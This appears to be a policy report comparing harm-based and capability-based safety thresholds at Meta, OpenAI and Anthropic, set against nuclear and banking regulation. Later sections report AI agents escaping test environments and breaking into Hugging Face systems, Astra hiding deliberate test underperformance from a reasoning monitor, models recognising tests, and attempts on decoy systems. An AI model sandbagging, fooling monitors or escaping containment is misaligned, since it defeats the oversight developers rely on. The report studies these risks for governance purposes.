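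The owner of a plant can use the result before anything goes wrong, for example when it wants to keep a backup pump out of service for longer during repairs. Under guidance that the commission first issued in 1998, the owner calculates how much the change would add to the yearly frequency of core damage. The commission will not normally consider a change that adds more than 1 in 100,000. It will generally consider one that adds less than 1 in a million, and for anything in between, the plant's total should be below 1 in 10,000. The commission weighs these numbers as part of a wider engineering judgement, but both sides can argue about specific figures.

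*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the American approach as unusual because regulators there use a limit on risk to decide which safety measures are adequate. Most industries compare a risk estimate with the limit directly. British nuclear regulators, for example, regard a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

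All of this depends on the estimates, which can leave out things that matter. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supplies at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Together with Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, that made five destroyed or badly damaged cores in roughly 14,500 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or about one per 2,900 reactor-years. The comparison is unfair to American plants, since it includes a Soviet design that no American regulator would have licensed and counts three reactors disabled by the same tsunami. But an estimate that assumes backup systems fail independently will be far too low if one event, such as a tsunami, can destroy all of them.

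### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The 1986 goals excluded sabotage because the commission had no basis for measuring its risk. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail, but nobody can say how often a well-armed group will attack a power station. The commission instead tests plants' defenses against sabotage with force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team of mock attackers tries to get past the guards.

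The commission first specifies the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including their weapons, skills and tactics. The plant identifies its "target sets", combinations of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. The mock attackers then try to reach everything in one of these sets and simulate destroying it. Both sides carry weapons fitted with lasers, and a second shift of armed guards protects the plant from real intruders. Since 2005, federal law has required an exercise at each plant at least once every three years. If the attackers expose a serious weakness, the owner must promptly add protection.

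The team never causes the forbidden event, just as the hackers stop one step before a bank transfer. In the 1990s, mock attackers still exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants they tested, even though the owners knew the dates in advance. The commission made the exercises more demanding after the attacks of September 2001.

Passing shows only that a plant can defeat the specified attackers on a night it had time to prepare for. The commission gives Congress a public summary each year but keeps the details of weaknesses secret because they could help attackers. An electricity company keeps its map of worst-case attacks secret for the same reason.

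### How long a British bank may stop working

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system. The accounts transferred safely, but the system didn't work properly, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to online banking. The bank took until December to return to normal. Regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022.

Since March 2022, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have required banks, insurers and other large financial firms to list their important business services, such as making payments or paying claims. The FCA counts a service as important if its failure could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. For each service, the firm then sets an "impact tolerance", the most disruption it could tolerate, which must include a length of time. A bank might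 decide, for instance, that customers can go without card payments for no more than a day.

The regulators accept that systems will fail and require the firm to restore the service before the harm becomes intolerable, whereas an NHS never event is not supposed to happen at all. The firm must map the people, technology, buildings and suppliers behind each service and test whether it could stay within its tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios, such as a cyberattack or the collapse of a supplier. It must assume in each test that the disruption has occurred, so it cannot avoid a test by arguing that the disruption is unlikely. The board must approve a written assessment. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could remain within their tolerances.

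In May 2024, the FCA published its observations on firms' preparations. Some firms had not properly explained why they had chosen a particular tolerance. Some needed more demanding tests or a better understanding of how they depended on outside suppliers. The FCA pressed firms to fix, before the deadline, the weaknesses they had found.

In March 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published figures from nine of the largest banks and building societies, which had suffered at least 803 hours of unplanned outages in 158 incidents since January 2023. These outages don't necessarily mean the rules failed, because the average incident lasted about five hours and many may have been within the banks' tolerances. The figures also predate the deadline and don't show how many outages the preparations prevented or shortened. To judge the policy, one would need to know how often firms exceeded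 their own tolerances and whether those tolerances were strict enough.

### Substitutes for an event that must never happen

In all three fields, somebody turned a harm into a fact about equipment or procedures that a named organisation could change. Surgeons already intend to avoid wrong-site surgery, so a rule that it must never happen doesn't tell them what to do differently. But a hospital manager told to remove air flowmeters knows what to do and can show an inspector when it is done. The nuclear limit on core damage gives a plant owner similar guidance about a backup pump, and a bank knows what to improve when it finds that it needs two days to restore a service with a one-day tolerance.

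The rarer the harm, the more a regulator needs such a substitute. With about 94 reactors in operation, a fleet exactly at the American limit would have about one core-damage accident a century. A regulator would have to wait many generations for enough accidents to judge whether the limit was being met.

A substitute is useful only to the extent that it is linked to the harm, and that link is easier to establish in some industries than in others. England's health and care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, told the NHS consultation that other safety-critical industries can largely automate their strong barriers and keep people as a last line of defence, whereas healthcare inherently depends on people. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI developers lack the failure records that nuclear engineers often rely on. A developer could still derive a capability threshold from a stated level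 of harm, as is done for the nuclear limits, but it would have less evidence connecting the two. Force-on-force exercises are the closer model for deliberate misuse because they don't require an estimate of how often attackers will come, though someone must still decide how capable an attacker the defences must be able to stop.

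## The case for starting from forbidden outcomes

Among large AI developers, Meta has the clearest policy that starts from the harm. Meta holds that a developer should first decide which catastrophes it must try to prevent, then ask whether a model would help cause one. It published its first safety framework in February 2025 and replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026.

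### From a catastrophe to a test

Meta's staff begin by naming a catastrophic outcome. They then work with outside experts, and for some risks with government officials, to write threat scenarios that could lead to that outcome. For each scenario they identify the "enabling capabilities", the abilities a model would need to help. Then they test whether the model could "substantially contribute" to the scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in it.

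The current list has eight outcomes. Three concern cyberattacks and fraud, and three concern chemical and biological weapons. The other two concern loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that power. An outcome belongs on the list only if it meets four criteria. The last column below applies them to the hospital example:

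| Criterion | What Meta requires | Ransomware that closes emergency departments |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a path to the outcome and simulate a scenario along it | Met: testers can attack a replica of a hospital network |
| Catastrophic | The harm is large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible | Met only if the attack spreads to many hospitals |
| Net new | Without general-purpose AI, existing tools can't produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker | Met only if AI makes such attacks much larger or cheaper, or opens them to weaker attackers |
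| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it | Met: patients may die within hours |

Meta deals with serious harms that fail a criterion, such as gradual ones, through other internal processes.

After testing a model without its safeguards, two named officers, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, place it in one of three tiers:

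| Tier | Which models belong there | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario | It may deploy the model |
| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a scenario | Restrict access to the weights, and deploy only once tested safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could "uniquely enable" one and no safeguard is enough in the planned setting | Restrict access further, continue development only if the risk is acceptable, and deploy only on the same terms as for a high-risk model |

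Under the 2025 version, Meta was to stop developing a critical model until it had found adequate safeguards, but under the 2026 version it is to "develop with mitigations".

### Large-scale fraud, from outcome to score

The third cyber outcome is mass casualties or "significant financial loss" from large-scale fraud, extortion and scams. In Meta's scenario, AI automates most of a scam operation, from choosing victims and winning their trust to moving the money, much more cheaply or quickly than without frontier AI. One example is pig butchering, in which scammers befriend people online and gradually persuade them to put money into fake investments. Criminals already do this on a large scale, so the outcome is net new only because the scenario specifies a lower cost or less time.

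Meta gives two examples of enabling capabilities: moving money through chains of accounts while evading money-laundering checks, and running tens of thousands of realistic accounts at once. To choose its tests, the company promises to find the biggest bottlenecks in current scams and measure whether a model could remove them.

Meta did the first part of this for Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the firm Charlemagne Labs analysed what scams cost and require. The firm concluded that AI could help criminals most with steps other than persuasion, such as hacking and researching targets. Meta tested persuasion anyway, reasoning that other tests already covered some of those skills and none covered long conversations.

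In the test, the model tried to talk a simulated victim into doing something unwise, such as clicking a link or installing software. Another AI model, secretly instructed to be sceptical, played the victim. It also judged how believable and consistent the attacker was, and for how many of up to five turns the attacker stayed plausible. The 852 scenarios ranged from romance scams to attacks on sophisticated targets. Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100. The best of four openly available models, Kimi K2.5, scored 54.0, though a length limit had cut off half of its replies. Meta concluded, partly from the cost analysis, that such a small advantage could not expand fraud enough to cause the catastrophe.

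That is a fair conclusion about Muse Spark's advantage over other models, but the scenario compares scams that use frontier AI with scams that don't. If all five models make scams much cheaper, Muse Spark's narrow lead over the other four doesn't show how large the saving is. Meta's cyber tests also didn't cover laundering money or running thousands of accounts, the two abilities in its own framework.

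For the next model, Muse Spark 1.1, Meta judged fraud by the conversation test alone. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives a score of 5.1, compared with 13.7 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but does not compare it with April's 57.3. The text describes a comparison with openly available models, but the chart shows three closed ones. In April, starting from the outcome had led to the useful finding that persuasion wasn't the main bottleneck. By July, this approach had little visible effect on the test, which any company interested in persuasion might have run.

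### Why start from the harm

Meta's main argument, made in the first version (Meta, 2025), is that abilities will change as the technology develops, while "the outcomes we want to prevent tend to be more enduring". Its own results illustrate how abilities change. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, Muse Spark succeeded in 65.4 percent of attempts in April. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 reached 92.9 percent, close to the maximum. A limit tied to that test would have needed replacing within three months, while the aim of preventing a catastrophic cyberattack would have stayed the same.

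The outcomes have been less stable than the argument suggests. In 2025 Meta's first cyber outcome was the automated takeover of a corporate network that had up-to-date software and the best available protection. An attack on a hospital with old software would not have counted. In 2026 Meta changed the outcome to an attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and assumed only the defences typical of that kind of organisation. The new wording is better. The old wording went out of date so quickly because it described an ability, and some current outcomes still describe abilities. For example, "proliferation" of known weapons to people with little skill is a change in who could carry out an attack, and it can occur without anyone dying.

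A second argument is that starting from outcomes focuses effort. Meta wanted to concentrate on the most urgent catastrophes instead of many theoretical risks, and to avoid calling a model dangerous merely because it had a particular ability. For example, Meta leaves nuclear weapons out of its tested outcomes for now because an attacker's main obstacle is getting the material, which a model can't supply. A developer that started from abilities might restrict what its model can explain about nuclear physics, which would inconvenience students and do little to stop a bomb. Leaving out nuclear weapons makes sense only if Meta is right about the obstacle, and it says it will keep consulting experts on the question.

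Forbidding an outcome also covers combinations of abilities. A developer with a separate limit for each ability could approve a model that stays just below all of them, even if an attacker could combine those abilities into a workable plan. If the developer has forbidden the result, any route to it counts. Meta allows for this by considering how an attacker might split a task between several models, and it can add a scenario without changing the outcome. But its staff can test only the routes that somebody has thought of, and Meta concedes that it can't claim to have anticipated them all. It has nothing like the engineers' float switch for most of its outcomes, so its tests cover only some of the routes that its policy covers.

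### What changes in the tests

Meta decides whether a model is high-risk by looking at what the model can do. In July it wrote that the threshold "is defined in terms of model capabilities". The forbidden outcome affects which abilities count and how much of the attack a model must be able to carry out.

Hacking is the clearest example. Under the framework, a model that solves fewer than 75 percent of simple puzzles in every category, with ten attempts at each, is rated moderate risk or lower. Any other model is provisionally high-risk until it has taken more realistic tests. Muse Spark solved 79 percent of the Cybench puzzles within ten attempts, so a limit on puzzle scores alone might have classed it as dangerous. In the harder tests, it solved 19 of 27 tasks that each required one kind of attack skill, but completed none of ten full attacks on networks of several computers. Meta rated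 its cyber risk moderate because it could carry out many of the steps but not combine them.

Muse Spark 1.1 got further, completing one of the ten network attacks in one of 20 attempts and gaining a first foothold in six, up from three. It also reproduced 59 percent of the real software flaws in another test, up from 43.5 percent. Meta could no longer rule out a high cyber risk, so it rated the risk high as a precaution. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 26 percent of its attempts at such network attacks, against 0.5 percent for Muse Spark 1.1, but Meta did not lower its rating on the grounds that attackers already had better tools. Its April reasoning about fraud, however, relied heavily on a comparison with other models. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and the framework doesn't make clear which comparison is right. An outcome must be net new compared with a world without general-purpose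 AI, but in studies that measure a model's uplift, the comparison group may use existing AI models.

How Meta plans to release a model also affects the model's rating. Muse Spark 1.1 was the first model in its family that outside developers could connect to their own tools, and Meta based its assessment on that riskier use. If Meta planned to publish a model's weights, it would also test what the model could do after an attacker trained it further.

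Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* rates a variant of Muse Spark that reasons for longer the same as Muse Spark itself. Both models were high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced the October launch of what the company called its most capable models. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta again could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. At launch, Meta published a model card, a short summary of the model and its tests, and promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon". Each time, Meta concluded that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and it released the model.

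That last judgement has the weakest connection to the forbidden outcomes. In Meta's example of a passing mark for biological weapons, the model must refuse or safely answer at least 80 percent of dangerous requests in one test, and at least 40 percent when attackers use typical tricks to get round its refusals. Muse Spark refused 98 percent of the direct requests. On severe hacking requests, automated attackers that kept adjusting their prompts still got prohibited help from Muse Spark 1.1 in 3.9 percent of cases with all its refusal systems on. Meta also monitors users for persistent misuse, so getting prohibited help doesn't necessarily lead to a successful attack. But Meta doesn't publish any calculation of the chance of catastrophe at a given refusal rate, so readers can't tell why the passing mark should be 80 percent rather than 70.

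### Loss of control

Meta can describe a ruinous fraud or a biological attack before it happens, but it doesn't try to do the same for loss of control. It writes that many of the possible harms, and their timing, "may not be reasonably foreseeable". Its two outcomes in this area are instead failures of the means of control, in which the company can no longer judge a model's safety before release or can no longer monitor what the model does in use. Meta chose these because it found that many routes to disaster involve one of them.

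These outcomes work like the nuclear regulators' limit on core damage, but Meta has no estimate of how often such a failure would lead to deaths. Meta assumes that a system that stopped performing as intended would eventually cause catastrophic harm.

The change of method matters because the rest of the framework depends on being able to name the catastrophe. When nobody can name it, Meta protects the controls it would need in almost any catastrophe. This is sensible and may even prevent harms missing from the list, but a company could maintain the same controls without naming any outcomes. Starting from outcomes therefore works best for harms that resemble ones people have already seen, such as fraud, sabotage or poisoning, and gives the least guidance about unprecedented harms.

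The other ratings also depend on these controls. A low score for hacking or biology is reassuring only if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognising tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta followed up and found evidence that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or Meta's decision to release the model. Meta did not find sufficient evidence that Muse Spark had deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, but it conceded that such tests alone could not rule this out for a sufficiently sophisticated model.

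Because ability alone doesn't show what a model is likely to do, Meta also measures how models tend to behave. For models above a certain level of ability, the framework gives an example limit of at most 50 percent on a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents. Muse Spark passed narrowly in April with 47.7 percent, when two leading rivals scored zero, and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1 percent. This limit is closer to a conduct rule than to a forbidden outcome. That summer, Meta reported unexpected autonomous behaviour during cybersecurity testing, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*. The lesson of that incident is also closer to a conduct rule, since staff can investigate such behaviour without waiting for a catastrophe.

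### Critics of the 2025 version

Within days of the first version's release, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, reviewed it in a piece titled *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025). The group welcomed Meta's acknowledgement that some models might be too dangerous to release, but objected that the framework covered only misuse by people, not what AI agents might do themselves. Meta added loss of control in the second version, which addresses this objection, but still set no thresholds for two of the dangers it describes there, the gradual loss of human oversight and the failure to contain a system.

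The group also objected that a model had to "uniquely enable" a scenario to cross the threshold. It asked whether a model would stay below the threshold if another model, or a small team of human experts, could do the same. Meta has since made "substantially contribute" its main standard, which should catch more models. Meta defines this as being a material factor, which still leaves open how much help is too much. An uplift study can also still make a dangerous model look harmless if the comparison group has access to other AI models.

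Another objection was that a model crossed a red line only if it had all the abilities a scenario required, so a model that helped with a single important step could be missed. The second version largely fixes this. For network attacks, it includes tests of whether a model can automate any one step that currently holds attackers back.

The Center for AI Policy pointed out that no American law required Meta to keep its promises, and called for binding, independent evaluations. No company can meet that demand by revising its own policy. New York's RAISE Act will meet part of the demand once it takes effect.

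In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute found gaps in the fuller frameworks. These gaps apply only partly to Meta's second version, which names the two officers who decide and gives numbers for some of its tests, but not for the catastrophes themselves. California's law sets numbers for catastrophes, while Meta's officers have to decide for themselves what counts as "large-scale casualties" or "significant financial loss".

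## The case for capability thresholds

Meta starts with a catastrophe and works back to the abilities a model would need to help cause it. OpenAI and Anthropic use the ability itself as the trigger, and Google DeepMind (2025) also builds its framework around critical capability levels. These policies grew out of if-then commitments, which require a company to delay a model's release if the model reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready. For the most dangerous abilities, the company must delay further development as well.

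Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, worked this way. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Settling the response early helps because a company can more easily promise a costly delay before a model exists than impose one in the week of a launch, when it has a product to protect.

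### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI was still applying these thresholds in September 2026. Like Meta, OpenAI starts from a harm. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The financial figure is more than a hundred times the one in California's law.

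To decide which abilities to track, OpenAI uses Meta's four criteria with little change and adds a fifth, that it can build tests whose results correspond closely to the potential for harm. It therefore researches dangers that nobody can yet measure well, such as a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown, instead of setting thresholds for them.

Each tracked area has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and a model at the Critical level opens a new route. The cybersecurity definitions refer to exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and to zero-day flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about.

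| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, either by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws | Without human help, the model can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal |
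| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment |
| What OpenAI must do | Protect the model from theft during development, and have strong safeguards against misuse before release | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

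High is the relevant level for ransomware attacks on hospitals. A model that could automatically attack an ordinary network would already reach that level, and few hospitals are as well defended as the targets in the Critical definition.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score that suggests a model may have reached a capability level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and can order deeper testing by experts. A high score doesn't automatically put a model over the threshold, because the group weighs all the evidence. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's senior leadership, which decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

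Keeping the threshold separate from the tests partly answers Meta's argument that limits on abilities go out of date. OpenAI has retired the hacking tests it used for the High level because newer models score close to the maximum, but it didn't have to change the definition of High.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December and still lists that version as the current one. It has four thresholds:

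| Threshold | Which AI systems cross it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Systems that significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Maintain its existing protections, including filters that block dangerous answers and special access for trusted users |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Systems that let a well-funded team do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists, with results as bad as COVID-19 or worse | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detecting such threats early |
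| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Systems that people rely on heavily, with wide access to sensitive assets and enough skill at deception that they could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later global catastrophe | Publish regular reports on its systems' abilities and behaviour, how it monitors them and how much risk remains |
| Automated research | Systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself | Log and analyse all critical AI development, strengthen security, examine its models' behaviour and submit its risk reports to outside review |

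Cybersecurity isn't on the list. The threshold for misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, depends on how a model is used as well as on its ability. The same model could cross it inside an AI company, where it helps to train its successors, but not as a homework helper.

The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has not promised to follow these recommendations on its own. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) ("Anthropic has activated part of its safety framework ahead of its stock market listing") attributes the news in its title to the Financial Times.

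The research threshold shows how hard some abilities are to define. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power together normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year. Doubling the speed would then mean two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

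Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of the threshold, but conceded that judging this took more subjectivity than it would like. OpenAI's definitions for hacking have lasted longer, perhaps because security experts already knew what a skilled human attacker does.

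### Testing an ability before anyone uses it

A developer can measure an ability while the model is still on its own servers. OpenAI did this with Astra, which it released in September 2026. To judge whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon, the company assumed that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four tests of that skill, with warning levels taken from the performance of human experts:

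| Test | Warning level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that scientists usually gain only by experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Astra exceeded three of the four warning levels under this scoring, but only two on its raw scores. OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution. It conceded that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that studies of people working in laboratories might change its conclusion. A model that can answer questions about experiments may still be unable to help a novice complete one. Still,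 OpenAI had this evidence before release, when it could act on it.

A test score shows only the minimum a model can do, since users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. Relying on the score also means assuming that the model tried. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes. With the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor had caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that hid its abilities in this way. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would do this unprompted. If a future model did, a low score would no longer be reassuring, and capability thresholds would lose much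 of their appeal.

### Control over the response

A capability threshold makes an AI developer responsible for safeguards it can put in place itself. The developer doesn't own the hospitals and power stations that its users might attack, but it can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, block dangerous answers, check who gets full access and protect the weights from theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. This leaves out the victims' own defences, and a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control. But if the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can change the safeguards within days of a worrying test result.

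One ability can also lead to many different harms. OpenAI considered three cyber catastrophes that Astra might contribute to: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. An attacker could begin any of these by finding an unknown flaw and building an exploit for it, so a single threshold for that ability covers all three. It also covers harms far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, such as a loss of a few billion dollars. Someone drafting a list of forbidden outcomes would have to think of each disaster separately.

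The same threshold applies when nobody is misusing the model. A model that can break into well-defended systems might also break out of the isolated environment where its developer tests it, or disable the software that monitors it. OpenAI warns in its framework that this could undermine its ability to manage every other risk. The case for capability thresholds is weaker for harms such as fraud, which criminals can commit by combining fairly ordinary skills.

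### The objection that ability is not harm

Misuse also requires access to the model, an intention to do damage and a way past the victim's defences. Access made a large difference in Astra's tests. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of testers' requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attacker could use a flaw. With the settings for approved security professionals, it completed 92 percent. The danger to a hospital therefore differed between the two settings, even though the model's underlying ability was the same.

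Restrictions based on ability also hinder defenders. The hospital's own security team needs to find the flaws in its systems before criminals do, and a model that refuses to build an exploit can't help the team check whether a flaw is serious. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its limits would block some legitimate defensive work.

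Supporters of thresholds reply that crossing one only obliges the company to look at these other factors. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group must then consider how the planned release could lead to severe harm and what would prevent it. OpenAI's thresholds also account for defences, since a model's level depends partly on how well defended its targets are.

Access and intent are also hard to rely on. Thieves can copy a model's weights, and users can find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around the model's refusals. A company may also widen access to gain customers, and with millions of users, it has to assume that some mean harm. It therefore makes sense to start with ability, which changes less once training is over. But this leaves the hardest decision for later, when the company must judge whether its safeguards are good enough. By then it has a product to protect.

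### How OpenAI handled Astra

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical in any area. In the weeks before OpenAI first said that Astra might receive this rating, the company's AI agents escaped from their test environments at least three times, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. In one case, agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had lowered its safeguards for the tests. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's.

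On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It ordered stricter isolation, stronger protection for the weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. Staff had to pause only the work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

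OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. A significant number of research tasks and the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, were still on hold. If the monitoring system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. The company also promised to revise its framework.

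OpenAI had confirmed the rating by 1 September and set out its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026) and in the system card two days later. Astra scored 100 percent on a test with 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI didn't trust that score, because some of the flaws had probably been in the model's training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-day flaws.

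OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it but gave it no ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections in 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the usual defences. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

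Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires exploits for "many" hardened systems without giving a number, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra didn't meet it. It chose the stricter rating, although that meant more delay and expense.

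OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to approved defenders. Ordinary users got a version that could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

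### Whether OpenAI kept to its framework

The rules that OpenAI wrote in April 2025 and its actions in 2026 match in some places better than in others:

| The framework | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | It announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, then rated Astra under the existing version |
| It must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | It paused work that didn't meet its new controls, continued other work and restarted the large training run on 28 August |
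| It must have safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release | It encrypted copies of the model, isolated risky work, monitored the model and tested its behaviour before staff could use it |
| It may release the model only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | It judged that they did, and released the model with limits on its hacking abilities |

The second row is the most debatable. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, but the framework's word is "halt". In OpenAI's defence, it had not confirmed the Critical rating in August, and its new controls could count as the safeguards it had to specify. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written down what a Critical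 standard was. Instead, it resumed a large training run for future versions of Astra four days before confirming that the current one was Critical.

An if-then commitment is meant to settle the response in advance. For Critical models, OpenAI had settled only that it would stop until it had worked out what to do, and it then did much of that work in a few weeks while a valuable model was on hold. The threshold still led OpenAI to slow down and impose expensive controls because of test results, before Astra had harmed anyone.

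The two-week training pause was partly due to the Hugging Face break-in, since it followed that incident rather than a test result. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical, its highest threshold, at the time, so that threshold gave no warning of the break-in.

Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that OpenAI had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That August, Anthropic held that its own most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

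Constantin is more sceptical and argues that a more dangerous model would depend on the same kind of containment that had just failed. OpenAI answers that, according to later tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. However, those safeguards were off during the internal testing in which the agents escaped. The new monitoring rules are a better answer because they also cover training and testing. OpenAI also put decoy systems within reach of its models during difficult hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into them in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures in such tests may still be unreliable elsewhere.

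A similar dispute arose at the High level in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first with that cyber rating. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly California's new law, by releasing the model. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

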